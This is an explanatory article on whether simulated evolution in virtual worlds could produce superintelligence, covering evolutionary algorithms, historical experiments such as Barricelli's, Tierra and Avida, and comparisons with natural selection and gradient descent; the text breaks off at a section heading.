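# Simulated evolution in virtual environments as a route to superintelligence

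## What is simulated evolution, and how could it lead to superintelligence?

Simulated evolution, or virtual evolution, is evolution in a population of programs or simulated creatures inside a computer. They reproduce with small random changes, and some variants leave more copies than others. Over many generations, the population changes in ways that no programmer planned. Engineers use the method to search for good designs, and biologists use it for experiments that would take too long with living things. A few philosophers and computer scientists have suggested using it to evolve a mind. Evolution on Earth produced human intelligence without a designer, so a large enough evolutionary process in a computer might do the same. It might then produce superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive field.

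### Variation, inheritance and selection

Suppose some rabbits on a cold island have thicker fur than others (variation). Thick-furred parents tend to have thick-furred young (inheritance), and thick-furred rabbits are more likely to survive the winter and breed (selection). After enough winters, most rabbits on the island will have thick fur, even though no rabbit tried to grow it and nobody chose which ones bred.

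Biologists distinguish the genome, the inherited description of an individual, from the phenotype, the body or behaviour that develops from it. Thick fur is part of an animal's phenotype and helps it survive winter, but its young inherit the genome. An individual's fitness is the number of viable offspring it leaves on average. Fitness depends on the surroundings, so fur that raises it in a cold place would lower it on a hot island.

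Evolution, on this account, does not require living tissue. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Taylor (2014) asks whether a programmer could put reproduction, heritable variation and competition for limited resources into a virtual world to start an evolutionary process that fills it with complex organisms. People have been trying to do this for about as long as digital computers have existed.

### The evolutionary loop

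The simplest way to put evolution into a computer is an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes a basic version in which each genome is a string of bits, that is, of ones and zeros. It runs as follows:

1. Fill the population with random strings.
2. Give every string a score. The rule for scoring is the fitness function, and in this setting the word "fitness" simply means the score.
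3. Choose parents, giving strings with higher scores a better chance.
4. Copy the parents, flipping each bit with some small probability. These flips are the mutations.
5. Replace the old population with the new one and go back to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is a generation, and Mitchell says a run usually lasts 50 to 500 or more generations. Mitchell also includes crossover, which is roughly equivalent to sex: two parents swap part of their strings before mutation. If 10000100 and 11111111 swap everything after the third bit, their offspring are 10011111 and 11100100.

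A small example, without crossover, shows how the loop works. The population is four strings of six bits, and each string's score is its number of ones, so the best possible string is 111111. In each generation, the two lowest-scoring strings are removed. The other two stay in the population, and each leaves one copy, which may contain an error.

| Generation | Strings, with scores | Average score |
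|---|---|---|
| Start | A 010010 (2), B 110100 (3), C 000100 (1), D 101101 (4) | 2.5 |
| First | B 110100 (3), D 101101 (4), E 110110 (4), F 001101 (3) | 3.5 |
| Second | D 101101 (4), E 110110 (4), G 111101 (5), H 110110 (4) | 4.25 |

At the start, A and C have the lowest scores and die. B leaves a copy, E, in which the fifth bit has flipped from zero to one, which raises its score. D leaves a copy, F, in which the first bit has flipped from one to zero, so F scores lower than D. In the next round, B and F die. D leaves G, whose second bit has flipped to one, and E leaves H, an exact copy. G is one flip away from the best possible string. If its next copy has a single error in a random place, the chance that the error flips the right bit is one in six.

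The mutations in this example were random, and one of them was harmful. The average score still rose because selection removed the bad results and kept the good ones, and later mutations built on those. The loop never used any knowledge of what the best string was. Computer scientists call this scoring rule OneMax, and *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the (μ + λ) EA* (2018) notes that its results hold equally when the target is a hidden string and the score counts the bits that match it.

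Six bits allow only 64 strings, so trying them all would be just as easy here, but this quickly becomes impossible as the strings get longer. Mitchell describes an experiment in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for a two-player game, using a population of twenty. Each genome had 70 bits, allowing more than a billion trillion possible strategies.

The example is also easy because every correct bit raises the score by itself, so a small improvement is always available. In many other problems, several changes may have to occur together before any of them helps, and until then selection has no improvement to favour. Much of the disagreement about evolving intelligence is over which kind of problem it is.

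### From bit strings to creatures and brains

In the example, the genome and the phenotype were the same thing, a row of bits. Usually they differ. Mitchell describes a robot that has to find its way from the entrance of a room to the exit. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits encode a journey of 100 moves. The bits are the genome and the journey is the phenotype. To score a genome, the computer lets the robot follow the moves and measures how far the robot ends up from the exit.

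Other systems have no supervising loop. A digital organism is a program that copies itself with errors and competes with others for memory, processor time or simulated resources. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes how this works in Avida, the most widely used software for such experiments. The genome is a sequence of instructions, some of which copy the genome, one instruction at a time, into a new region of memory. Occasionally, a copying error replaces an instruction with a random one. A program that copies itself faster than its neighbours takes over more of the memory, without anyone ranking the programs.

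To evolve something like a brain, researchers mostly use neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine what the network does. A genome can list the weights or hold a recipe for growing the network. The usual way to set weights, though, is gradient descent, which works out how each weight affects a measured error and then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Gradient descent gets a direction for every weight at every step, while an evolutionary algorithm gets only a score for each whole individual. But evolution can work where nobody can calculate such a direction, for instance on the shape of a body or the instructions of a self-copying program.

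### Von Neumann and Barricelli

The theory came before the experiments. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but living things reproduce, and some of their descendants become more complex over evolutionary time. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his aim as finding a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce without outside control and perhaps grow more complex.

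Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin explain von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine in their chapter *From Idea to Reality*. The machine has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, and it carries a tape with an encoded description of a machine. The building unit follows the tape as instructions and builds the machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy. If the tape describes the machine that carries it, the machine reproduces. Using the tape both as instructions and as something to copy avoids an infinite regress, in which every description would have to contain a description of itself. It also makes evolution possible, because a change to the tape alters the offspring and passes to later generations.

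Von Neumann worked out one version in detail, on a grid of square cells that change state by fixed rules (a cellular automaton). The machine and its tape needed about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time, and the first, somewhat simplified implementation appeared in 1995. Taylor points out that the design allowed machines to become more complex, but that von Neumann did not address what would cause them to do so.

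Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, took a more experimental approach on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe* that on the night of 3 March 1953, Barricelli filled the computer's small memory with random numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of playing cards. His simulated world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number.

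In Barricelli's earliest trials, on graph paper, numbers could only reproduce and mutate. A number copied itself as many cells away as its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative, so a 3 in cell 10 put another 3 in cell 13. When two numbers were due to be copied into the same cell, a different number appeared there. The population adapted for a while and then settled down, and Barricelli complained that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". The 1954 paper on this work, published in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), concludes that Darwin's principle applies to anything that reproduces and mutates, including numbers, but does not by itself explain how a process like biological evolution gets started.

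Barricelli's remedy was to change the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby, which determined where the copy went. Numbers then formed groups that could reproduce only as a whole. Over thousands of generations, one dominant kind gave way to another, parasites appeared, and some groups could repair damage. Barricelli also set evolved groups against each other, and the results indicated that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

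In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli had groups competing for the same cell play a board game for it, with part of each group's numbers read as its strategy. Play improved in several runs, though not consistently, and in one run a parasite disrupted the improvement. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated the early experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Their list of Barricelli's findings includes a limit that would become familiar: worlds with one rule throughout gave rise to organisms but not to open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling down. Worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer.

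For the next three decades most researchers treated evolution as a practical tool for optimisation. In the 1960s and 1970s John Holland developed the genetic algorithm, the kind of evolutionary algorithm that Mitchell describes. Researchers returned to Barricelli's larger ambition when the computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field of artificial life in 1986 and organised its first conference the following year. Tierra and other worlds of digital organisms came soon after.

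### The proposal

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) compares intelligence with flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The argument is that intelligent machines can exist, but it leaves open whether making them requires copying nature. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without flapping their wings. By 1998 Moravec was also proposing to imitate evolution itself, by evolving robots from the bottom up in several stages that would parallel the evolution of the human brain, according to an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998).

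In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, people should in principle be able to do so much faster by using the intelligence they already have. He lists artificial evolution, in which a population of AI systems undergoes variation and selection, as one possible method. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish this idea from the broader argument that human engineers will find some method or other. The narrower claim is that evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers could match some of what biological evolution achieved, including human-level intelligence.

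In its simplest form, the proposal rests on two premises: evolution made human minds without foresight, and computers can run evolution faster than nature does. A large enough virtual world might therefore produce minds like ours, and later better ones.

Simulated evolution is attractive partly because nobody would need to understand intelligence first. The programmer supplies a world and the rules of reproduction, and selection produces the design. It could also be much faster than biological evolution. A generation in Avida typically takes a few seconds, according to *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*. At five seconds each, a million generations would take about two months, while a million human generations would take some 25 million years. But Avida's organisms are very short programs, and simulating a creature with a large brain and a long life would take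 far more computing per generation.

Getting from human-level minds to more intelligent ones requires a separate argument. Chalmers's argument relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, since making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Artificial evolution probably is extendible, because whoever had evolved a human-level mind could improve the algorithm and keep running it. Such minds might also help design their successors. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, adds that machine minds could run much faster than biological ones, and that each new copy could start with everything its predecessors knew. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent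 human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The proposal depends on at least eight assumptions. The first seven mainly concern whether the route could work in principle, and the eighth concerns whether it is feasible in practice.

1. Human intelligence came about through a mechanical process of evolution. Someone who thinks that evolution needed supernatural help, or some other ingredient that no machine could reproduce, will reject the proposal here.
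2. It was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains with one in which almost every planet with life fails to produce intelligence.
3. A program can be intelligent. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this purpose, which sets aside the question of whether the program would be conscious.
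4. The virtual world is rich enough. Its inhabitants have to face problems that reward general reasoning, and their genomes have to be able to describe a mind that can solve them.
5. Selection favours intelligence on balance. Shulman and Bostrom note that better brains can cost energy and delay maturity, so a world may reward clever behaviour and still not select for it.
6. Evolution in the virtual world keeps going long enough, and does not settle into a state where nothing new appears.
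7. It does not stop at the human level. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans sit at a peak from which no easy path leads to more intelligent systems.
8. There is enough computing power for the population, its brains and its world, or there are enough shortcuts to make up the difference. One shortcut is to skip the evolution of cell chemistry, since computers already run on electricity.

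## How does virtual evolution differ from natural and artificial selection?

Human brains evolved by natural selection, without anyone choosing which individuals should breed. To evolve minds in a computer, people have to design the world and the way its inhabitants copy themselves, and often the score that determines which ones survive. This looks more like dog breeding than natural selection. How much we can learn about virtual evolution from human evolution depends on what these processes have in common.

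### Three conditions that all of them can meet

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich) starts from three conditions for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Second, individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

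The rabbits on the cold island, a kennel of dogs and the six-bit strings from the earlier example all meet Lewontin's three conditions. The strings had different numbers of ones, those with more ones left copies, and the copies kept most of their parents' bits. The conditions don't specify where the variation comes from or why some variants leave more offspring, so a breeder or a programmer can introduce the variation or determine which variants reproduce more.

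Some populations appear to evolve but fail one of the conditions for evolution. Most computer viruses copy themselves, and some spread further than others, but their copies do not vary, so selection has nothing new to act on. If the loop in the bit-string example had replaced each discarded string with a random one, high-scoring strings would still have survived longer, but the new strings would have inherited nothing from them.

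Lewontin's definition of natural selection includes dog breeding, but most people use the phrase only for cases in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Boudry and Friederich regard this as a dispute about words, but warn against changing definitions in the middle of an argument. For example, someone who shows that a computer program meets Lewontin's conditions needs a further premise about what does the selecting before concluding that the program will evolve as wild animals do.

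### Breeders who plan and breeders who don't

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders and distinguished two kinds of selection they practise. In methodical selection, a breeder has a result in mind and chooses parents to reach it. In unconscious selection, people favour the specimens they like best. A farmer who eats the poor layers and keeps the good ones may have no plan to change the breed, but after some decades the hens will lay more eggs. Darwin used such cases to introduce natural selection, in which no person does the selecting.

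Darwin also thought that breeders were at a disadvantage because they can act only on what they can see, while natural selection acts on every internal organ and every slight difference in constitution. A programmer's fitness function has the same limitation, since it rewards only what it measures.

Darwin's methodical and unconscious selection both have counterparts in computing. Writing a fitness function is methodical selection. A researcher who keeps the runs that look lively and deletes the dull ones is selecting unconsciously, and selects whole worlds instead of individuals. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* describes a spectrum of human control over digital evolution. At one end, people set up self-replicating organisms and then only watch. At the other, they control every aspect of reproduction and selection, though a computer may carry out their instructions automatically.

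### The same arithmetic for a breeder, a drought and a food rule

Breeders have a formula for how far a population will move in one generation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the difference between the offspring's average and the old average. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. (It is a single quantity with an awkward symbol, and nobody has to square anything.)

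Suppose the maize plants in a field have an average height of 100 centimetres, and a breeder takes seed only from plants that average 120. Then S is 20. If the heritability is 0.4, R is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the next crop will average 108 centimetres. The other 12 centimetres of the parents' advantage came from things they could not pass on, such as better soil.

Suppose the roots in a population of wild plants average 100 centimetres deep. A drought kills many of the plants with shallow roots, and the survivors' roots average 120 centimetres. With the same heritability, the next generation's roots will average 108 centimetres.

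The final example is a simulated world in which any creature that has eaten ten pieces of food produces an offspring. The creatures' average speed is 100 units. Faster creatures find more food, and the parents average 120, counting each parent once per offspring. If chance events during growth cause much of the variation in speed, the heritability might again be 0.4, and the offspring would average 108.

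The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the cause of selection differs. The breeder wanted tall maize, while the drought favored deep roots without anyone intending it. The programmer wrote a rule about food that favored speed without mentioning it. The programmer also influences heritability, which no one controls in nature. If the genome fixed a creature's speed exactly and copying were perfect, h² would be 1 and the offspring would average 120.

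The formula predicts change over only one generation. Ten rounds of the same selection would take the maize from 100 to 180 centimetres if h² and S stayed the same, but selection tends to reduce heritable differences, which mutation has to replenish. The formula also applies only to traits that already exist, so it can't be used to estimate how long a population would need to evolve a new organ or a capacity such as language. The proposal to evolve minds depends on such new capacities.

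The table compares the three processes in other respects.

| | Natural selection | Artificial selection | Virtual evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects | Survival and reproduction in the surroundings | A breeder's choice of parents | A score, or survival and copying under the world's rules |
| Is the criterion written down? | No | Sometimes, for example as a breed standard | A score is. Otherwise, only the rules for birth and death are |
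| Where variation comes from | Mutation and, in many species, sex | The same, plus crosses that the breeder arranges | Copying errors and crossover, which the programmer builds in |
| What is inherited | Mainly the genome | Mainly the genome | Bits, network weights, body plans or program instructions |
| Who made the environment | Nobody, though organisms alter it | People made the farm, but not the climate or the chemistry | The programmer, though organisms can be part of one another's surroundings |
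| Can it be paused, copied or rerun? | Rarely, though some microbes survive freezing | Rarely, though breeders can store seed | Yes, exactly, if the computer saves its state and its random numbers |

The difference in the last row is an advantage for research. A programmer can return a simulation to the moment before an important mutation, change one thing and run it again, which nobody can do with the evolution of life on Earth.

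### Scores and rules

The biggest division within virtual evolution is between explicit selection, which uses a score the programmer defined, and implicit selection, which depends only on which individuals survive and copy themselves.

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) quotes the physicist Norman Packard's definitions from 1988, which draw a similar distinction. In extrinsic adaptation, a fitness function fixed in advance assigns a number to every possible member of the population. If the function counts the ones in a string, for example, 110110 scores 4 regardless of what the other strings are. In intrinsic adaptation, there is no such function, and the members of the population change in response to their interactions with one another. How well a rabbit does, for instance, depends on the foxes, the grass and the other rabbits, all of which are evolving too.

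Thomas Ray, the biologist who created Tierra, argued that only the intrinsic kind could come close to nature. In most evolutionary simulations, according to *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), the organism is a passive data structure that the simulator mutates, evaluates and copies. Because the organism cannot copy itself, the programmer has to decide beforehand what will count as success, and selection can reward only what the programmer thought of. Self-replicating programs can instead "invent their own fitness functions". They can evolve ways of exploiting one another that nobody foresaw, and each new way changes what is advantageous for the rest.

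Tierra's programs compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to space. Ray writes in *Tierra* that the ability to replicate is the only clearly defined fitness criterion he imposed. According to *introduction to digital evolution*, a simple test of whether an organism really replicates itself is whether a mutation could make it unable to. Organisms in Tierra and Avida pass because a mutation can damage their instructions for copying, but strings in an ordinary genetic algorithm fail because the algorithm copies any string that scores well. The test does not suit every system. In Stringmol, for example, organisms cannot copy themselves and rely on others to do it, as may have happened when life began.

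Miconi replies to Packard and Ray that a world without any fitness function is impossible, because the programmer always has to write rules for when an individual dies and when it reproduces, and such rules are what people mean by a fitness function. Miconi suggests that Packard and Ray were getting at the difference between those written rules and their consequences. Suppose that any individual with enough energy may produce one offspring. This rule is explicit, but it does not specify how to get the energy. That depends on the rest of the world, and selection will favor whichever heritable traits help. Miconi calls the result an implicit fitness function. In *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995), for example, agents live on a periodically replenished resource, and their survival and reproduction depend on how well they find it and on their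 internal metabolism.

Leaving out the score does not achieve much by itself. If the only way to gain energy is to cover as much ground as possible, Miconi points out, the implicit fitness function amounts to "move very fast". It is as fixed as any written score, and the programmer has merely specified it in a roundabout way. Things change when the individuals' traits affect one another's success, which biologists call coevolution. Miconi classifies worlds by how far this goes:

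- At level 0, the world's design fixes in advance what is advantageous, and coevolution plays no significant role.
- At level 1, the inhabitants affect one another's fitness, but everything converges on one stable way of succeeding.
- At level 2, several ways of succeeding emerge in response to each other, until the process settles down or goes round in circles.
- At level 3, new ones keep emerging without end, which is open-ended evolution.

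An experiment can test the lowest step by letting a single individual evolve while the rest of the population stays fixed. If the outcome is the same as when the whole population evolves, coevolution did not affect it.

Miconi's own world, Evosphere, shows how much can depend on a written rule. Its creatures have jointed bodies, live on the surface of a small sphere, and start with a fixed amount of energy, which they lose slowly with time and quickly through injury. When a creature dies from a blow, a mutated clone of its killer replaces it. After any other death, the replacement comes from parents picked at random. The rules do not reward any particular way of moving, but in most runs the creatures evolved to roam quickly and hit whatever was near. A creature that wounded another without killing it gained no more than any bystander, and selection favored aggression only because killers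 were cloned. Each run tended to converge on one superior body, and Miconi placed the world at level 1.

Coevolution can also happen inside a game that never changes. When programmers evolve chess players against each other, each improvement in one player makes it harder for its opponents to win, but the rules stay the same. *Creativity in Evolution* criticizes many coevolutionary experiments because their organisms compete in a game that somebody specified and cannot develop new games.

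Taylor accepts part of Miconi's reply, but argues that how much the programmer has to fix depends on how the world represents its organisms. In Tierra, a program's instructions lie in shared memory, where other programs can read them. Its registers and instruction pointer (small stores that the program needs to run) lie outside that memory. The system gives every offspring a new set, so mutation cannot alter them. Taylor's alternative is full embodiment, in which an organism consists entirely of parts that obey the general laws of the world. The organism then has to reproduce using those laws, so the programmer doesn't need to write a separate rule for reproduction. The organisms in von Neumann's and Barricelli's worlds were fully embodied, but they were easily damaged because nothing protected them from their surroundings.

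Miconi is right that even in a fully embodied virtual world, someone has written the laws, and those laws limit what can reproduce. But physical laws also limit what can reproduce in nature, although nobody wrote them. Ray's claim also needs a qualification because, as Taylor notes, self-replication does not guarantee new kinds of interaction. A program in Tierra can read and run its neighbour's instructions but cannot take them away, so nothing in Tierra could evolve to eat its neighbours.

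### Evolution, or a model of it?

Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether digital evolution is real evolution, as chess played on a computer is real chess, or only a model of evolution, as a simulated storm is only a model of a storm.

Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, takes the second view. "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it," he told Discover (2005). The programs in Avida replicate, mutate and compete with one another, rather than representing organisms that do. Ray had similarly described his own work as an attempt to "synthesize rather than simulate" life.

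Pennock (2007) argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* that a simulation always captures some relevant property of the thing it simulates and omits another, and that practical purposes determine which properties are relevant. The same system can therefore count as a simulation in one context and a real instance in another. Digital organisms simulate organic evolution, since they lack much of what living things have. In another relevant sense they are instances of evolution, and biologists can use them to test hypotheses about it. They are also useful in teaching. In *Exploring the Relationship between Experiences with Digital Evolution*, Lark, Richmond and colleagues describe a classroom version of Avida that avoids many of the difficulties of working with living organisms.

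In a letter to Discover, Carl Rardon objected that organisms need a metabolism before they can reproduce, let alone evolve, and that there is no biology without chemistry. The printed reply was that metabolism and evolution are separable, since Avida's organisms reproduce and evolve.

The reply seems right about selection, because none of Lewontin's conditions requires chemistry. But the lack of chemistry affects what can evolve. Taylor points out that organisms in Tierra and Avida make their copies "out of thin air", without collecting any material. So they have no reason to fight over one another's bodies, and food chains cannot form.

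Avida mixes natural and artificial selection. Its programs can speed up their reproduction by solving computational problems that the experimenters have chosen. In one well-known study, Taylor notes, the experimenters provided nine rewards for increasingly complex tasks. The programs copied themselves, so the selection was real, but people had decided what would be valuable. This is a bit like a wild population living around a feeder that opens only for animals that can work the latch.

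The dispute hardly matters to an engineer. Evosphere's creatures have simulated limbs and fight simulated battles, but their evolved genomes are real data that someone can copy and use. If a program evolved in such a world could prove theorems, the proofs would be real too. The dispute matters more when people treat digital organisms as evidence about life on Earth. An Avida experiment can show that selection can build a complex function from simpler ones, but not how often planets produce brains, because that depends on chemistry, ecology and geological history, which Avida leaves out.

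### More and less Darwinian populations

Perhaps the question of whether something is "really" natural selection does not need a yes or a no. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and that they differ along several dimensions at once. He pictures a "Darwinian space", in which each population has a position. Boudry and Friederich list four of its dimensions:

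- how faithfully individuals copy their genomes
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, such as eggs and sperm
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, that is, whether small changes to a genome usually make small differences to fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics and not on accidents

Paradigm cases of natural selection, such as rabbits, have accurate but imperfect copying, plenty of variation, a fairly smooth fitness landscape and specialised reproduction. Slime moulds are more marginal because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells. Empires are also marginal because, although some grow at the expense of others, they have no clearly defined offspring.

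Dogs are close to rabbits on all four dimensions because breeding uses the same biology. Virtual populations can fall almost anywhere on them because the programmer sets so many of the conditions. One such condition is the rate of copying errors. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair then remove nearly all of them. In animals and plants, the final rate is generally no more than one in ten billion. Ordinary computers copy short programs almost perfectly, so a programmer who wants evolution has to add errors and can choose how many.

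Designers can also partly control how smooth the landscape is. Ray worried that ordinary machine code is brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks the program. He therefore gave Tierra its own language of only 32 instructions, close in size to the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter "words" for 20 amino acids. By Ray's count, the language of Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a computer's memory, has about 100 billion different instructions if the numbers inside them are included. Tierra and simple genetic algorithms have no specialised reproduction; they copy the whole organism.

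Boudry and Friederich think another dimension, how far intelligent agents direct the process, matters most for AI. Agents can design the variation or choose what survives, and Boudry and Friederich think the second has greater consequences. In a wild population, nobody does either. A dog breeder leaves mutation to chance but chooses the parents. A genetic algorithm with a written score is similar to dog breeding in this respect, while Tierra is closer to a wild population. A system in which a language model proposes the changes would be even further from a wild population than dog breeding is, because its variation is also informed.

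Virtual evolution that more closely resembles natural selection is not necessarily better at producing minds. Breeders can change a trait much faster than natural selection usually does, provided that they can recognise the trait and choose parents by it. But human intelligence evolved without anyone directing the process, so it is most directly a precedent for virtual worlds where people have the least say in what evolves. A programmer who selects creatures by an intelligence score has more control, but can rely less on that precedent and has to know how to measure intelligence in creatures that at first have hardly any.

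### Why gradient descent is something else

Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent, which does not involve a population. For example, if a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)², the best value of w is 3. At w = 1, the error is 4 and its derivative, or slope, is 2(w − 3) = −4, so a small increase in w reduces the error. Gradient descent moves w in the direction opposite to the slope's sign, by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.4, and the error falls to 2.56.

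An evolutionary algorithm would make copies of the network with random changes, for example with weights of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3. Their errors are 4.84, 3.61 and 2.89. The algorithm keeps the copy with a weight of 1.3, because it has the smallest error, and repeats the process without calculating a slope.

The methods require similar amounts of work with one weight but vastly different amounts with a million. Calculating the slope for every weight takes only a few times as much work as calculating the error once, while measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take about a million trials. If all the weights change randomly at once, the effects mostly cancel out.

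Gradient descent also does not meet Lewontin's conditions. There is only one network, so there are no variants to compare, and the network changes without dying or reproducing. Gradient descent is more like an animal learning during its lifetime than a lineage evolving.

The mathematics is closer than this suggests, though. Suppose the heights in the maize example have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and therefore a variance of 400. A selection differential of 20 then means that relative fitness rises with height at an average slope of 20 ÷ 400 = 0.05 per centimetre. The heritable part of the variance is 0.4 × 400 = 160, and 160 × 0.05 gives the same response as before, 8 centimetres. So the population also moves by a slope multiplied by a step size, where the step size is its heritable variance. But that step requires a whole population of different plants, and the information about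 the slope comes from which plants leave seed.

Gradient descent also resembles explicit selection. Adami (1995), one of the creators of Avida, observes that fitness functions and error functions both lie outside the adapting system, and that such a system can never learn anything beyond the boundaries they set. By that standard, training a neural network is like breeding dogs, whereas Tierra's programs evolve without an external fitness function.

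Gradient descent also needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights. A world like Tierra has no such error, because a program there either completes a copy of itself or fails to, and changing one instruction can switch it from one outcome to the other.

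## What has evolved in virtual worlds so far?

Ray started each run of Tierra with one hand-written program in a block of memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. This "ancestor" was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. By the time the computer had executed about 400,000 instructions, the ancestor's descendants filled 80 per cent of the memory, and a routine called the reaper began killing programs to make room. Old programs and those that made many errors tended to die first.

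### Parasites in Tierra

To reproduce, the ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory for an offspring and calls its copying routine. The end marker is the pattern 1110, and the copying routine's marker is 1100. Ray traced what happens when a mutation changes the third digit of 1100, which creates an end marker in the middle of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying routine, but it can run a neighbour's if one is close enough. The offspring is now a parasite, and it outcompetes its host because it has less to copy.

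Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance. A 45-instruction parasite could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely, but when Ray placed it between two resistant hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out. Later, a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance.

Hyperparasites evolved to exploit parasites. When a parasite called a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors were closely related, and some evolved into programs that could reproduce only in groups, by jumping into one another's code. Programs that exploited this cooperation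 then invaded the groups.

All of these strategies are ways to copy a program with less computation or by exploiting another program. The programs in Tierra had no other problem to solve, and its runs eventually stopped producing new kinds of interaction.

### Sims's creatures

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together. The creatures were made of jointed blocks and lived in water or on the ground. The genome contained instructions for growing the body and could reuse the same part several times, so a single mutation could lengthen every leg. Small circuits linked sensors for touch, joint angle and light to the forces that moved the joints.

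Sims used explicit selection, scoring creatures on how fast they swam or walked, how high they jumped or how well they followed a light. A typical run had a population of 300 and lasted 50 to 100 generations. It produced swimmers that moved like snakes, others that paddled with flippers, and walkers that shuffled or hopped in ways an engineer would be unlikely to design. In another experiment, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and the one closer to the cube at the end won. Some evolved to grab the cube, some to cover it, and some to push the opponent away.

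The creatures also exploited mistakes. If the simulated physics had a bug that produced free energy, they tended to evolve to use it. Tall creatures could also score well as walkers by falling over, so Sims had to prevent this. His creatures are still among the most striking products of virtual evolution, but each did little beyond the behaviour he had scored.

### A complex function in Avida

Selection can improve a swimming stroke a little at a time, but it is harder to see how it could build something that works only when many parts are in place. Darwin faced this difficulty with the eye. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied the problem in Avida, using a logic function called EQU in place of an eye. EQU compares two strings of bits and writes a one wherever they agree, so for 1100 and 1010 the answer is 1001. The experiment used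 32-bit strings and gave no reward if even one bit of the answer was wrong.

Avida's language had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs zero if both input bits are one and outputs one otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus instructions to read the data, store intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. The ancestor in the experiment could copy itself but performed no logic, and no single mutation could give it even the easiest function.

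Performing the easiest of the nine rewarded functions doubled a program's supply of processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. These factors compounded, so a program that performed all nine received more than 33 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, it appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, counting only generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. That step was a single mutation, but EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation just before it destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its fitness, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The lineage survived the harmful mutation by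 luck, since only two individuals ever had the damaged genome.

Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time. They ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function was rewarded. It evolved at least once under all 36 conditions, so no particular simpler function had to be rewarded. But when the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

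This is encouraging for the proposal to evolve minds because selection can assemble a complicated function if simpler ones are rewarded along the way. But it also suggests that a programmer must decide which simpler functions to reward. Here the researchers could rank them by counting the NANDs each required. Nobody has a comparable ranking of the abilities that lead to general intelligence.

### Self-copying programs from random code

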